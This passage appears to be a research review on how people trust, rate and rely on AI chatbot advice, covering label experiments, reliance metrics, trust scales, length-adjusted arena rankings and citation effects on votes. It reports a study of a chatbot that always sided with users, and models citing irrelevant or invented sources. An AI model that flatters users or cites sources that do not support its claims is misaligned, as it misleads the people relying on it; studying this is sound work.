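Research on AI labels measures distrust more directly. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people, in which identical answers to medical questions were presented as the work of a physician, an AI chatbot or both. In the first experiment, people rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable under the AI label than under the physician label, and also less empathetic, though no harder to understand. Crediting a physician alongside the AI did not improve the ratings. The second experiment, with a representative British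 sample, found the same pattern.

Later experiments found similar penalties. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, with a note telling half of them that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) found that people in the United States considered health advice more credible from a nurse than from ChatGPT or an "AI nurse". The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source, or more. People found accurate but counterintuitive advice less credible whoever gave it.

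A gap in ratings between a physician and a chatbot could exist without any distrust of AI in Visser and colleagues' sense, because people may trust physicians a good deal and have no particular expectation of the chatbot. Reis and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without a label, so they can't tell whether the AI label lowered ratings or the physician label raised them. Wang and colleagues compared the AI label with no label and found that the AI label lowered ratings, which is better evidence of distrust. But readers of the unlabelled version probably assumed that a journalist had written it, because the page looked like the BBC's website.

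*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) included an unlabelled group and a group that saw false labels. The 285 participants read financial advice with the same facts and recommendations, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. Putting a human label on the AI-style advice raised its quality rating by 0.42 standard deviations compared with no label. It raised the rating for how well the advice fitted the person's situation by the same amount, but a correct AI label raised that rating almost as much (0.40), so any label may have this effect. The correct label did not significantly lower any rating. People preferred the planner's style to the AI style even without labels, so some of what looks like prejudice against AI may be a dislike of how it writes.

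Distrust of AI also varies between people. Landrum and colleagues found that participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. An average label effect near zero could therefore come from two groups with strong, opposite expectations.

The penalty may matter less for ratings of chatbots than these experiments suggest. According to the research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), it appears mainly where people believe that some of the content comes from AI and some does not. Someone who opens a chatbot already knows that the replies come from AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" above a live chat and found no detectable effect on any rating, as reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

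### Whether people also stop following the advice

In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, stated willingness to follow the advice fell as well, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 18.5% did so for the AI service and 19.3% for the physicians' service, a difference well within chance. Participants were judging other people's problems, and saving a link is very different from taking medical advice, but it was the only thing they did in the experiment besides giving ratings.

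Other measures of influence show a similar split. The AI label in Wang and colleagues' experiment made people less interested in basic income but no less supportive of it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Kapadia and colleagues found that the human label raised the perceived quality of AI-style advice, but reported no significant effect on intentions to trust or rely on it. Their three labelling groups averaged fewer than 100 people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

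The clearest case is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the most detailed one also lowered the rating of response quality. Yet people who saw a warning were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends. The margins of error allow for a small effect on how right people felt, but the warnings lowered the ratings more than they reduced the chatbot's influence.

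A low rating from someone who distrusts the source is weak evidence that they will ignore the output. Stated willingness to follow advice is also a rating, which may be why it falls when other ratings do. People may also use a source they rate poorly. For example, a student may trust a lecturer more than a chatbot but ask the chatbot because it is available at midnight.

### Checking and challenging answers in real conversations

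Outside experiments, distrust of an answer might show in the user's next message. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified these replies as checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") or accepting, which meant carrying on without questioning the answer. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time.

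Most features that went with more checking also went with more challenging. When an answer included a refusal, for instance, the odds of checking rather than accepting were 1.83 times as high, and the odds of challenging were 2.09 times as high. Only expressions of uncertainty clearly favoured one over the other, and they favoured checking only slightly. Among longer conversations, 14.0% of those about technical help were in the group with the most checking and challenging, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. This is more likely to be because bad code fails when users run it, while a dull paragraph gives them nothing to look up, than because they distrust the chatbot more about code than about prose. Checking therefore probably doesn't measure distrust alone.

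Biswas and Lin stress that their labels describe visible acts, not private trust. A person may ask for a source because she needs to cite it, or because a mistake would be serious even if it is unlikely. Asking "Are you sure?" even implies some trust, since the user is asking the same system to confirm its own answer. A user may challenge an answer only because she happens to know the right date.

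Users can also distrust an answer without showing it in these conversations. A user who looks the answer up elsewhere and then continues counts as accepting it. If a user closes the window out of distrust, the answer is left out of the data, because Biswas and Lin could include only answers that received a reply. The labels also contain some error, as a human reviewer agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels.

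## Measuring trust and reliance alongside the rating

Conversation logs rarely show what a user does with an answer after closing the window. A researcher can find this out in an experiment if the participant has a decision to make and the researcher knows the right answer.

Suppose a study tests a chatbot that answers questions about tenancy law. A participant reads a question, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and answers yes or no on her own. She then reads the chatbot's output, answers the same question again, and rates the output. After the last question, she fills in a trust scale about the chatbot. The researcher now has a rating for every question, a record of whether each output changed her answer, and a trust score for every participant. Raees and Papangelis found a two-stage design, with one answer before the advice and one after, in 20 of the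 22 experiments they reviewed.

### What the first answer adds

A participant whose final answer matches the chatbot's may have followed its advice or may have already had the same answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that separate these possibilities. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Someone who agrees with the chatbot on 70 of 100 questions from the start, and never changes an answer, has an agreement fraction of 70% and a switch fraction of zero.

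Some people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagreed with the chatbot and then changes their mind ends up with its answer, so an unstable opinion looks like reliance. A comparison group that answers twice without seeing any output shows how often this happens. If 10% of that group switch and 40% of the people who saw the output do, the output accounts for about 30 of the 40 percentage points.

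Answering first also makes people less likely to follow the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested it as a way to reduce overreliance. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and 48% of the time on average under the other three designs. A two-stage study will therefore tend to underestimate how much people over-rely on a chatbot that simply answers.

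A separate group without AI help avoids this problem. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. However, a researcher can see only that the AI misled many people, not which ones, and so cannot check whether those people rated it highly.

### Choosing a trust scale

Most researchers adapt a trust scale from earlier work. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7: that they can trust the AI, that it will provide reliable support, that it keeps their best interests in mind and that it is trustworthy. The statements draw on studies of sales staff and online shops. Buyers have good reason to wonder whether a seller has their best interests in mind, but it is harder to know what participants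 mean when they agree with that statement about a program that spots fake hotel reviews, like the one in this study.

Answers to the four statements were correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 (the maximum is 1). This is evidence that the statements measure one thing, but not necessarily trust. Four statements about how pleasant a chatbot was would probably give a high alpha too.

The scale should name the system and the task, since a person may trust a chatbot with recipes but not with leases. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues used the single statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). One statement is quick enough to repeat every few questions, which helps if trust changes during the session, but a single answer is noisier than an average of four. To measure distrust in Visser and colleagues' sense, the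 scale also needs statements such as "I expect this chatbot to mislead me".

Statements about future use are best left out of a trust scale, because they would make trust, preference and reliance look more closely related than they are. *To Trust or to Think* uses the statement "I would like to use this system frequently" to measure preference, separately from trust.

### The order of the questions

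Participants should give their second answer before they rate the output. A participant who has just rated an output 90 out of 100 may feel she ought to go along with it, in which case the questionnaire itself creates a link between rating and reliance. Answering first can also bias the rating, because someone who has just adopted an answer may rate it highly to justify the choice. But the decision is harder to measure well than the rating, so it makes sense to protect it first. A researcher with enough participants can also have a random half rate first and see whether the results differ.

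Participants should not learn whether they were right until they have finished, because with feedback after each question, their ratings would partly reflect whether their decisions were right. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback on two practice reviews but not on the 16 that counted.

### Making reliance cost something

By Lee and See's definition, trust applies only where a person stands to lose by being wrong. If a participant loses nothing by giving a wrong second answer, she can adopt the chatbot's answer out of politeness or to finish sooner, and the researcher learns little about what she would do with her own deposit. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so following bad advice cost them a little money. In *To Trust or to Think*, only the top performer in each batch of participants earned a bonus, of $3, so most had little reason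 to care about any particular answer.

Paying for correct first answers also helps. If only the second answer earns money, people may click through the first without thinking, and the change from a careless answer to a considered one then looks like reliance. For medical or legal questions, money has to stand in for the real stakes, because a researcher can't let people act on advice she knows is wrong.

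### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. They divide these cases into two groups and calculate a separate measure for each:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

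Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. One minus relative AI reliance is the rate of underreliance, and one minus relative self-reliance is the rate of overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. They also leave out cases where both are wrong.

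In the following example, with invented numbers, two groups of people each use a different assistant.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: person switches | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| First answer right, advice wrong: person holds firm | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Person follows the advice | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
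| Person ends up right | 38 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

People follow assistant A in 46 cases, switching to right advice in 32 and giving up a right answer in 14. They follow B in 29 cases, switching to right advice in 24 and giving up a right answer in 5. Yet they end up right 38 times with A (32 switches to right advice plus 6 right answers kept) and 39 times with B (24 plus 15).

Suppose people give A the higher rating. Accuracy can't explain it, at least in these cases, because both assistants were right 40 times out of 60, and people didn't make better decisions with A. But they did follow A's advice more often. The rating may reflect their readiness to rely on A or their trust in it, or some feature of A, such as a confident tone, may raise both ratings and reliance. Trust becomes a more plausible explanation if A also scores higher on the trust scale. If the trust scores are equal, the researcher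 should look for another explanation, perhaps how pleasant A's answers are to read.

With only two assistants, any difference between them could explain the ratings, so the researcher should also compare ratings for individual outputs. If people rate the 14 wrong outputs they followed as highly as the 32 right ones they followed, and rate the outputs they rejected lower, the rating tracks reliance. If they rate the right outputs they followed well above the wrong ones they followed, they noticed something about quality that did not affect their decisions.

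A developer who chose A for its rating would get an assistant that leads people to give up a right answer 14 times in 20, compared with 5 in 20 for B. A may still be the better choice if wrong advice is rare, because people end up right more often with A as long as the advice is wrong in less than about 31% of the counted cases. With 45 right and 15 wrong pieces of advice, for instance, they would end up right 40.5 times on average with A and 38.25 times with B.

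Someone who followed every piece of advice would have been right 40 times, more often than either group. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for appropriate reliance than most definitions do, requiring a person with advice to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If nothing changed in the cases left out of the count, neither A's users nor B's would meet this standard.

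*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applied the two-stage design to advice from language models, gets a single number by dividing the rate at which people switch to right advice by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. This gives 1.1 for A (0.80 divided by 0.70) and 2.4 for B (0.60 divided by 0.25). A ratio near 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice about equally often. But someone who switches to right advice only 10% of the time and to wrong advice 2% of the time gets a ratio of 5, despite ignoring nearly all the useful advice.

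The overall share of good decisions can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If advice is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall share of good decisions, even if they are no better at spotting mistakes.

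A's pattern also occurs in real data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the first and 1.0% to 24.6% for the second.

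### Whether preferences follow trust

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports results from Prolific's HUMAINE study, in which 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain talked to 28 models and compared them on five dimensions. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner and 65% on "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

If both figures cover the same comparisons, people named an overall winner in 90% of them but saw a difference in trust, ethics and safety in only 35%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, which is most of those with a winner, people preferred one model while rating the two equal on that dimension.

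But the dimension combines three things, which weakens the conclusion. Someone who trusted one model's facts more but thought both models were harmless might well have chosen a tie. A conversation about holiday plans also gives people little chance to judge a model's ethics. Some people may have chosen a tie because they couldn't tell which model to trust more, which is reasonable after one conversation. Asking people separately whether they expected the model's next answer to be right would have been more informative.

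### Whether people follow the systems they trust

People who say they would rely on a system tend to follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between participants' scores on a scale of trust and intentions and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Because the scale covers intentions as well as trust, some of the correlation may be between what people said they would do and what they did. Scores were lower among people who consulted the underlying evidence more often and higher among people who used the AI's explanations more.

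In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The reviews were chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them. Participants who trusted the classifier more were more likely to switch to right advice and less likely to hold firm against wrong advice. Trust therefore predicted following advice in general, with no sign that it helped people tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues label the coefficients, 0.06 and −0.05, as standardised, but effects that small would not be statistically significant with 199 people. They are probably changes per point on the seven-point trust scale. If so, each extra point of trust went with about 6 percentage points more switching to right advice and 5 points less holding firm against wrong advice.

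Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. Half of the participants saw which words had influenced the classifier. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group, but the two groups' average trust scores were almost identical (4.40 and 4.45). The difference in switching was barely statistically significant, so the result needs to be replicated. If the difference is real, measuring trust alone would have missed it.

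In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teaching assistant, and they could use a chatbot at any hour without being judged. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it when stuck at two in the morning. Eight students' accounts of their own habits can't show how common this is, but they give researchers a reason to ask what alternatives a person had.

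In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether a warmer or more personal assistant gains more trust and reliance. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and said that experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, chatted with an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant wrote either neutrally or with praise and emojis. For half the participants, it also framed its arguments in terms of their work, studies or hobbies.

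Participants noticed the warmth and the personal touches, but neither had a detectable effect on trust or on the final decision. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of those who first approved the budget later rejected it. Every group talked to the assistant, so the study can't rule out that some participants would have changed their minds without it. It also can't show whether relying on the assistant was appropriate, because the scenario had no right answer and the decision had no consequences for the participants.

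Yazan and colleagues measured trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable a person feels relying on it. Only trust in competence predicted the final decision (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). This fits the idea that liking an assistant differs from acting on its advice, but the evidence is weak. The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the researchers did not test whether one predicted reliance better than the other. They also measured trust after the decision, so participants may have considered the assistant competent because they had just followed its advice.

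Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more, in that they were more likely to side with it. They may have judged its arguments on their merits despite trusting it less, or they may have overrated their ability to do so.

Lowering trust doesn't necessarily help people decide when to rely on a system. In Zhou, Tu and colleagues' *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models, then read sample conversations about health. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health lowered it further, but overall they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Compared with the disclaimer, the cards raised that confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among those who least enjoyed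 analytical thinking.

Zhou and colleagues recorded no decisions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have relied on the chatbot less, or more selectively. The cards did shift stated preferences for some tasks. They changed how people weighed a chatbot against a search engine for medical questions, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship, a difference that a single trust score would not show.

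### Whether people act on the outputs they rate highly

A study of programming tools offers some evidence that ratings and reliance are correlated. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks, either alone or with one of seven language models. Some models suggested code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. The software recorded how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from a reply, and programmers rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10 at the end. For ratings and time, the table combines the two forms of help.

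| Model | Helpfulness rating | Suggestions that programmers accepted | Chat replies that they copied from | Time per task, compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.19 | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.09 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds shorter |

Programmers accepted and copied the most code from the model they rated highest and the least from the one they rated lowest, but performance did not follow the same order. CodeLlama-34b had the lowest rating, yet people who used its chat version finished tasks about 23% faster (margin of error 3% to 39%) than those who used the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Its chat replies took about twice as long as the other models', and many users complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Both problems would annoy a programmer but might not slow the work much.

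The evidence that ratings and reliance agree comes from averages for a handful of models, and the differences between the two CodeLlama models in acceptance and copying could easily be due to chance. Whether they agree also depends on what counts as reliance. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. When Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 had survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. By that stricter measure, reliance agreed with performance and not with the ratings. A developer who counts acceptances as a sign of reliance should also check how much of the code people keep.

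In Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 experiment, most participants preferred the version of an AI that left them worse at catching its mistakes. They judged whether the share of fat in a meal was above a given level, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation for the recommendation was a set of photos of similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 65% trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, they got the right answer 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photos. When the AI was right, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical setup and got the same main results.

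The preference also depended on whether people had a decision to make. In a companion experiment, 183 people saw the same two kinds of explanation but were shown the meal's true fat content and only had to predict what the AI would decide. This time, 62% preferred the AI with the photos. An annotator who compares explanations without acting on them is in much the same position, so their choice may be a poor guide to what someone making a decision would prefer.

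## Comparing ratings with accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues planned their AI's errors, but their participants had to spot them themselves. Many people who rate a chatbot's answers must do the same. They can judge accuracy directly only if they already know the right answer or can easily find it, as a programmer can by running code.

The tenant with the withheld deposit can't do either. She can see that the chatbot's answer is clear and detailed and cites a section of a housing act, and she may take these as signs that it is right. She may also judge it by how plausible it sounds, which works badly when the truth is surprising, as Landrum and colleagues found with health advice.

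Surface features such as length can still lead raters to the correct answer. If models that get the law right also tend to write longer answers, a rater who always picks the longer one will choose the correct answer more than half the time without recognising any errors. A developer who finds that raters usually prefer correct answers therefore can't conclude that they noticed which answers were correct.

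### The matched-pair test

To find out whether raters notice errors, a researcher needs pairs of otherwise similar answers, one right and one wrong. Someone who has not seen the votes must decide which answers are right. In this example with invented numbers, tenants vote on pairs of answers about tenancy law, a solicitor then marks the answers, and the researcher keeps the 300 pairs in which exactly one is correct.

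| The correct answer is… | Pairs | Correct answer wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 180 | 126 | 70% |
| About the same length | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Shorter | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| All pairs | 300 | 183 | 61% |

Tenants chose the correct answer in 61% of all pairs but in only 55% of pairs with equally long answers, so the overall figure is weak evidence that they can spot mistakes. Length moves the correct answer's share by 15 percentage points in either direction, while correctness adds only 5 points to the 50% expected from guessing. Those 5 points could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the 60 equal-length pairs is about 13 points. The researcher would need about 400 such pairs to reduce it to 5.

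Discarding 240 of 300 pairs is wasteful, so researchers often adjust for length statistically instead. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a method that predicts preferences from the difference in length and other features, then sets that difference to zero. The preferences in that case came from an automated judge, but the same idea works for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies it to Chatbot Arena by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

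log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + γz

Here z is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers, put on a common scale, and γ is the weight that voters give to length. A 20-word difference therefore counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 words, but small between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, but their coefficients were at most 0.031, compared with 0.249 for length. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

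An adjusted score still reflects tone and anything else the researcher left out of the model, so it is not a measure of accuracy. Adjusting for length can also remove some of the credit for being right, because working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

A researcher can avoid these problems by planting the errors herself. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) compared how crowdworkers, experts and language models judged deliberately flawed answers, and found the bias its title describes. Changing a single fact in a correct answer, such as a deadline from 14 days to 40, gives the closest match because length and style stay the same. Suppose solicitors pick the correct version 90% of the time and tenants 52%. The error is clear to someone who knows the law, but a tenant's vote is almost no evidence of which version is right. Planted errors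 may be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make, so the test should also include some real mistakes.

### Irrelevant citations in Search Arena

A citation lets the rater check a claim, but it also makes an answer look well researched to a rater who never opens the source. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affect votes in the section of Chatbot Arena where models can search the web. They collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models in seven weeks. LMArena, which runs the site, showed some citations in a standard format and others in the model provider's own, because a distinctive format could reveal which model wrote the answer. King, Miroyan and Wu write that visitors vote for the answers they find "most helpful, trustworthy, or insightful", so a vote may reflect trust, usefulness or both.

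Few visitors can have checked every source. Each answer typically cited about six, so checking the sources in both answers at two minutes each would take 24 minutes per vote.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers into claims and classify the content of the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. An answer that would otherwise win half of its votes would therefore win 57.1% with one unit more of supporting citations and 56.8% with one unit more of irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

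Miroyan and colleagues follow LMSYS's method, which divides the difference between two counts by their sum, so one unit does not equal one citation. Six citations against four counts the same as three against two, and one against none the same as ten against none. LMSYS does not define the last step, which puts the result on a common scale, but that step probably divides by the standard deviation across all votes. If so, one unit is roughly the size of a typical difference between two competing answers.

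Miroyan and colleagues' conclusion that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations is a little too strong. With about 800 conversations, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.14, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for supporting citations. An answer that makes more claims also tends to have more citations of both kinds, so voters may have been rewarding thoroughness or length. The evidence that irrelevant citations did not put voters off is much firmer.

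A claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant. In the examples they looked at, Miroyan and colleagues found invented connections, loosely related sources and claims that differed slightly from what the source said. A voter who already knew that a claim was true had little reason to mind a useless link. The coefficients are therefore evidence about whether people check sources, and only indirect evidence about whether they prefer accurate answers.

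Some preferences that look superficial may have good reasons. Voters tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia and favour those that cited technical sites, blogs or social media. Miroyan and colleagues found that the Wikipedia articles cited in the rejected answers were often too broad for the question or unsuited to one about recent events. One voter who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a more up-to-date report from a news outlet.

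### Researchers who marked down irrelevant citations

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern among researchers who voted on answers to questions about scientific literature. The study recruited 102 researchers, many of them doctoral students. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. A language model labelled the citations behind 3,000 votes. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, while Miroyan and colleagues separated them.

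The table compares the two sets of coefficients. Each percentage is the share of votes an answer would win after a one-unit increase if it would otherwise win half.

| Increase of one unit in… | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57.1%) | 0.155 (53.9%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (56.8%) | −0.154 (46.2%), including contradicting ones |
| All citations | 0.209 (55.2%) | 0.039 (51.0%) |
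| Length | 0.334 (58.3%) | 0.141 (53.5%) |

The researchers preferred answers whose sources supported the claims over answers whose sources did not, and the number of citations hardly affected their choices. When they judged some of the same pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. A second expert in a similar field agreed with them 82% of the time.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and found that more citations made an answer less likely to win. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between two answers' citation counts lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, whereas Zhao and colleagues' coefficient implies a rise of about 1 point. Both results can be right, because Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant. An answer that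 cites ten papers once each has much more variety than one that cites two papers five times each, and variety raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points. If variety stays the same, a higher count mostly means citing the same papers again, which may annoy readers without telling them anything new.

Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 pairs of answers from ResearchQA, a dataset in which 31 annotators with doctoral-level training compared answers to research questions. In some answers, the numbered citations did not match the reference list. The text might cite a number missing from the list, or the list might include a source the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 10.1 percentage points.

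A reader can notice a missing reference without opening any source, so this penalty does not show that annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims. The penalty is still sensible, since a missing reference may mean that the model invented one. Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as substitute judges, and the models did not penalize missing references as strongly. A developer who replaces annotators with models could therefore lose this penalty.

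The size of the penalty is uncertain. With 169 pairs, the margin of error is probably about 7 points. Every pair also compared the same two models, and the analysis did not adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model produced more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, the estimated penalty would partly reflect those other faults.

### Expertise, task or method of collection

Expertise could explain much of the difference between Search Arena and SciArena, because it makes citations easier to check. A researcher who knows the papers in her field may recognise from the author and year that a cited paper has nothing to do with the claim. Someone who asks Search Arena which laptop to buy would have to open the link to check.

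The tasks also differed. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 excerpts from scientific papers, so an answer with more citations did not reflect a wider search. In Search Arena, each model did its own searching. Perplexity's sonar-pro cited more sources when it retrieved more material, and it won 63.9% of its votes in those cases, compared with 57.6% when it retrieved less. Voters may have rewarded the extra research rather than the extra citations. People who ask about scientific literature also often want the references themselves, whereas someone choosing a laptop may care only about the recommendation.

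How the votes were collected could also affect the results. Zhao and colleagues trained their voters and removed headings, bold text and lists from the answers, so fewer surface features could influence the votes. They also grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the negative coefficient might come mostly from contradictions, and researchers might hardly mind irrelevant citations.

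Comparing the two studies cannot separate these explanations. A researcher could test the role of expertise by showing the same pairs, under the same instructions, to scientists inside and outside the relevant field. If only those inside the field penalised irrelevant citations, expertise would be the likely cause. The researcher could also pay a random half of the voters to open every source. If they then penalised irrelevant citations as SciArena's researchers did, the other voters' indifference would probably come from the effort of checking. A developer could reduce that effort by showing the relevant passage beside each claim.

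### Questions with answers that people can look up

Ratings are strongest as evidence of accuracy when people can easily check the answer. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena both with and without web search, and hid the citations. Of 544 votes, 143 favoured the version with search, 156 favoured the version without it, and 245 were ties. But when people asked for a specific fact, they favoured the version with search (p = 0.012). Search makes Gemini models much more accurate on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, so voters probably favoured the more accurate version on these questions.

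This evidence is less conclusive than it sounds. Miroyan and colleagues looked at eight kinds of question, and if search made no difference to any of them, there would still be about a 9% chance of at least one result this strong. But one would most expect a difference on factual questions. The result was much stronger in Search Arena, where a model without search competed against models with it, but voters there could see citations. The answers based on searches also tended to include exact dates and figures, and some voters may have liked this precision without checking the details.

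Length also mattered less on factual questions, with a coefficient of 0.156 compared with 0.334 for all questions. This is consistent with people going less by surface signs when they can judge the content, but they may also simply want shorter answers to factual questions.

Ratings track accuracy less closely across whole models. Ten of the models in Search Arena answered between 89% and 93% of a sample of SimpleQA questions correctly but won from 29% to 67% of their votes. GPT-4o-mini with search was right 91.2% of the time and won 29.3% of its votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 90.6% of the time and won 66.7%. A developer can't use a model's rank to estimate its accuracy on short factual questions.

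Voters may still have considered accuracy. The sample had 500 questions, so most of the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error, and when models are nearly tied on accuracy, differences in their popularity must have other causes. Short factual questions also made up only about a fifth of what people asked on Search Arena. The popular models may have been more accurate on the rest, which SimpleQA does not test.

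It is plausible that preference and correctness largely agree where raters can check the answers, and SciArena's results on citations fit that view. But neither Miroyan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong and compared those marks with the votes, as the matched-pair test requires. Being able to check one answer also may not help people judge a longer piece of work. Mozannar and colleagues' programmers could run any code the model gave them, yet their ratings did not track how quickly they finished their tasks.

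### Ratings of a whole working session

*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) compared ratings with both the quality of finished work and the effort it took. In 184 sessions, people worked with AI agents to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or summarise research. In another 42 sessions, people used GPT-5.1 to analyse a dataset and make a chart.

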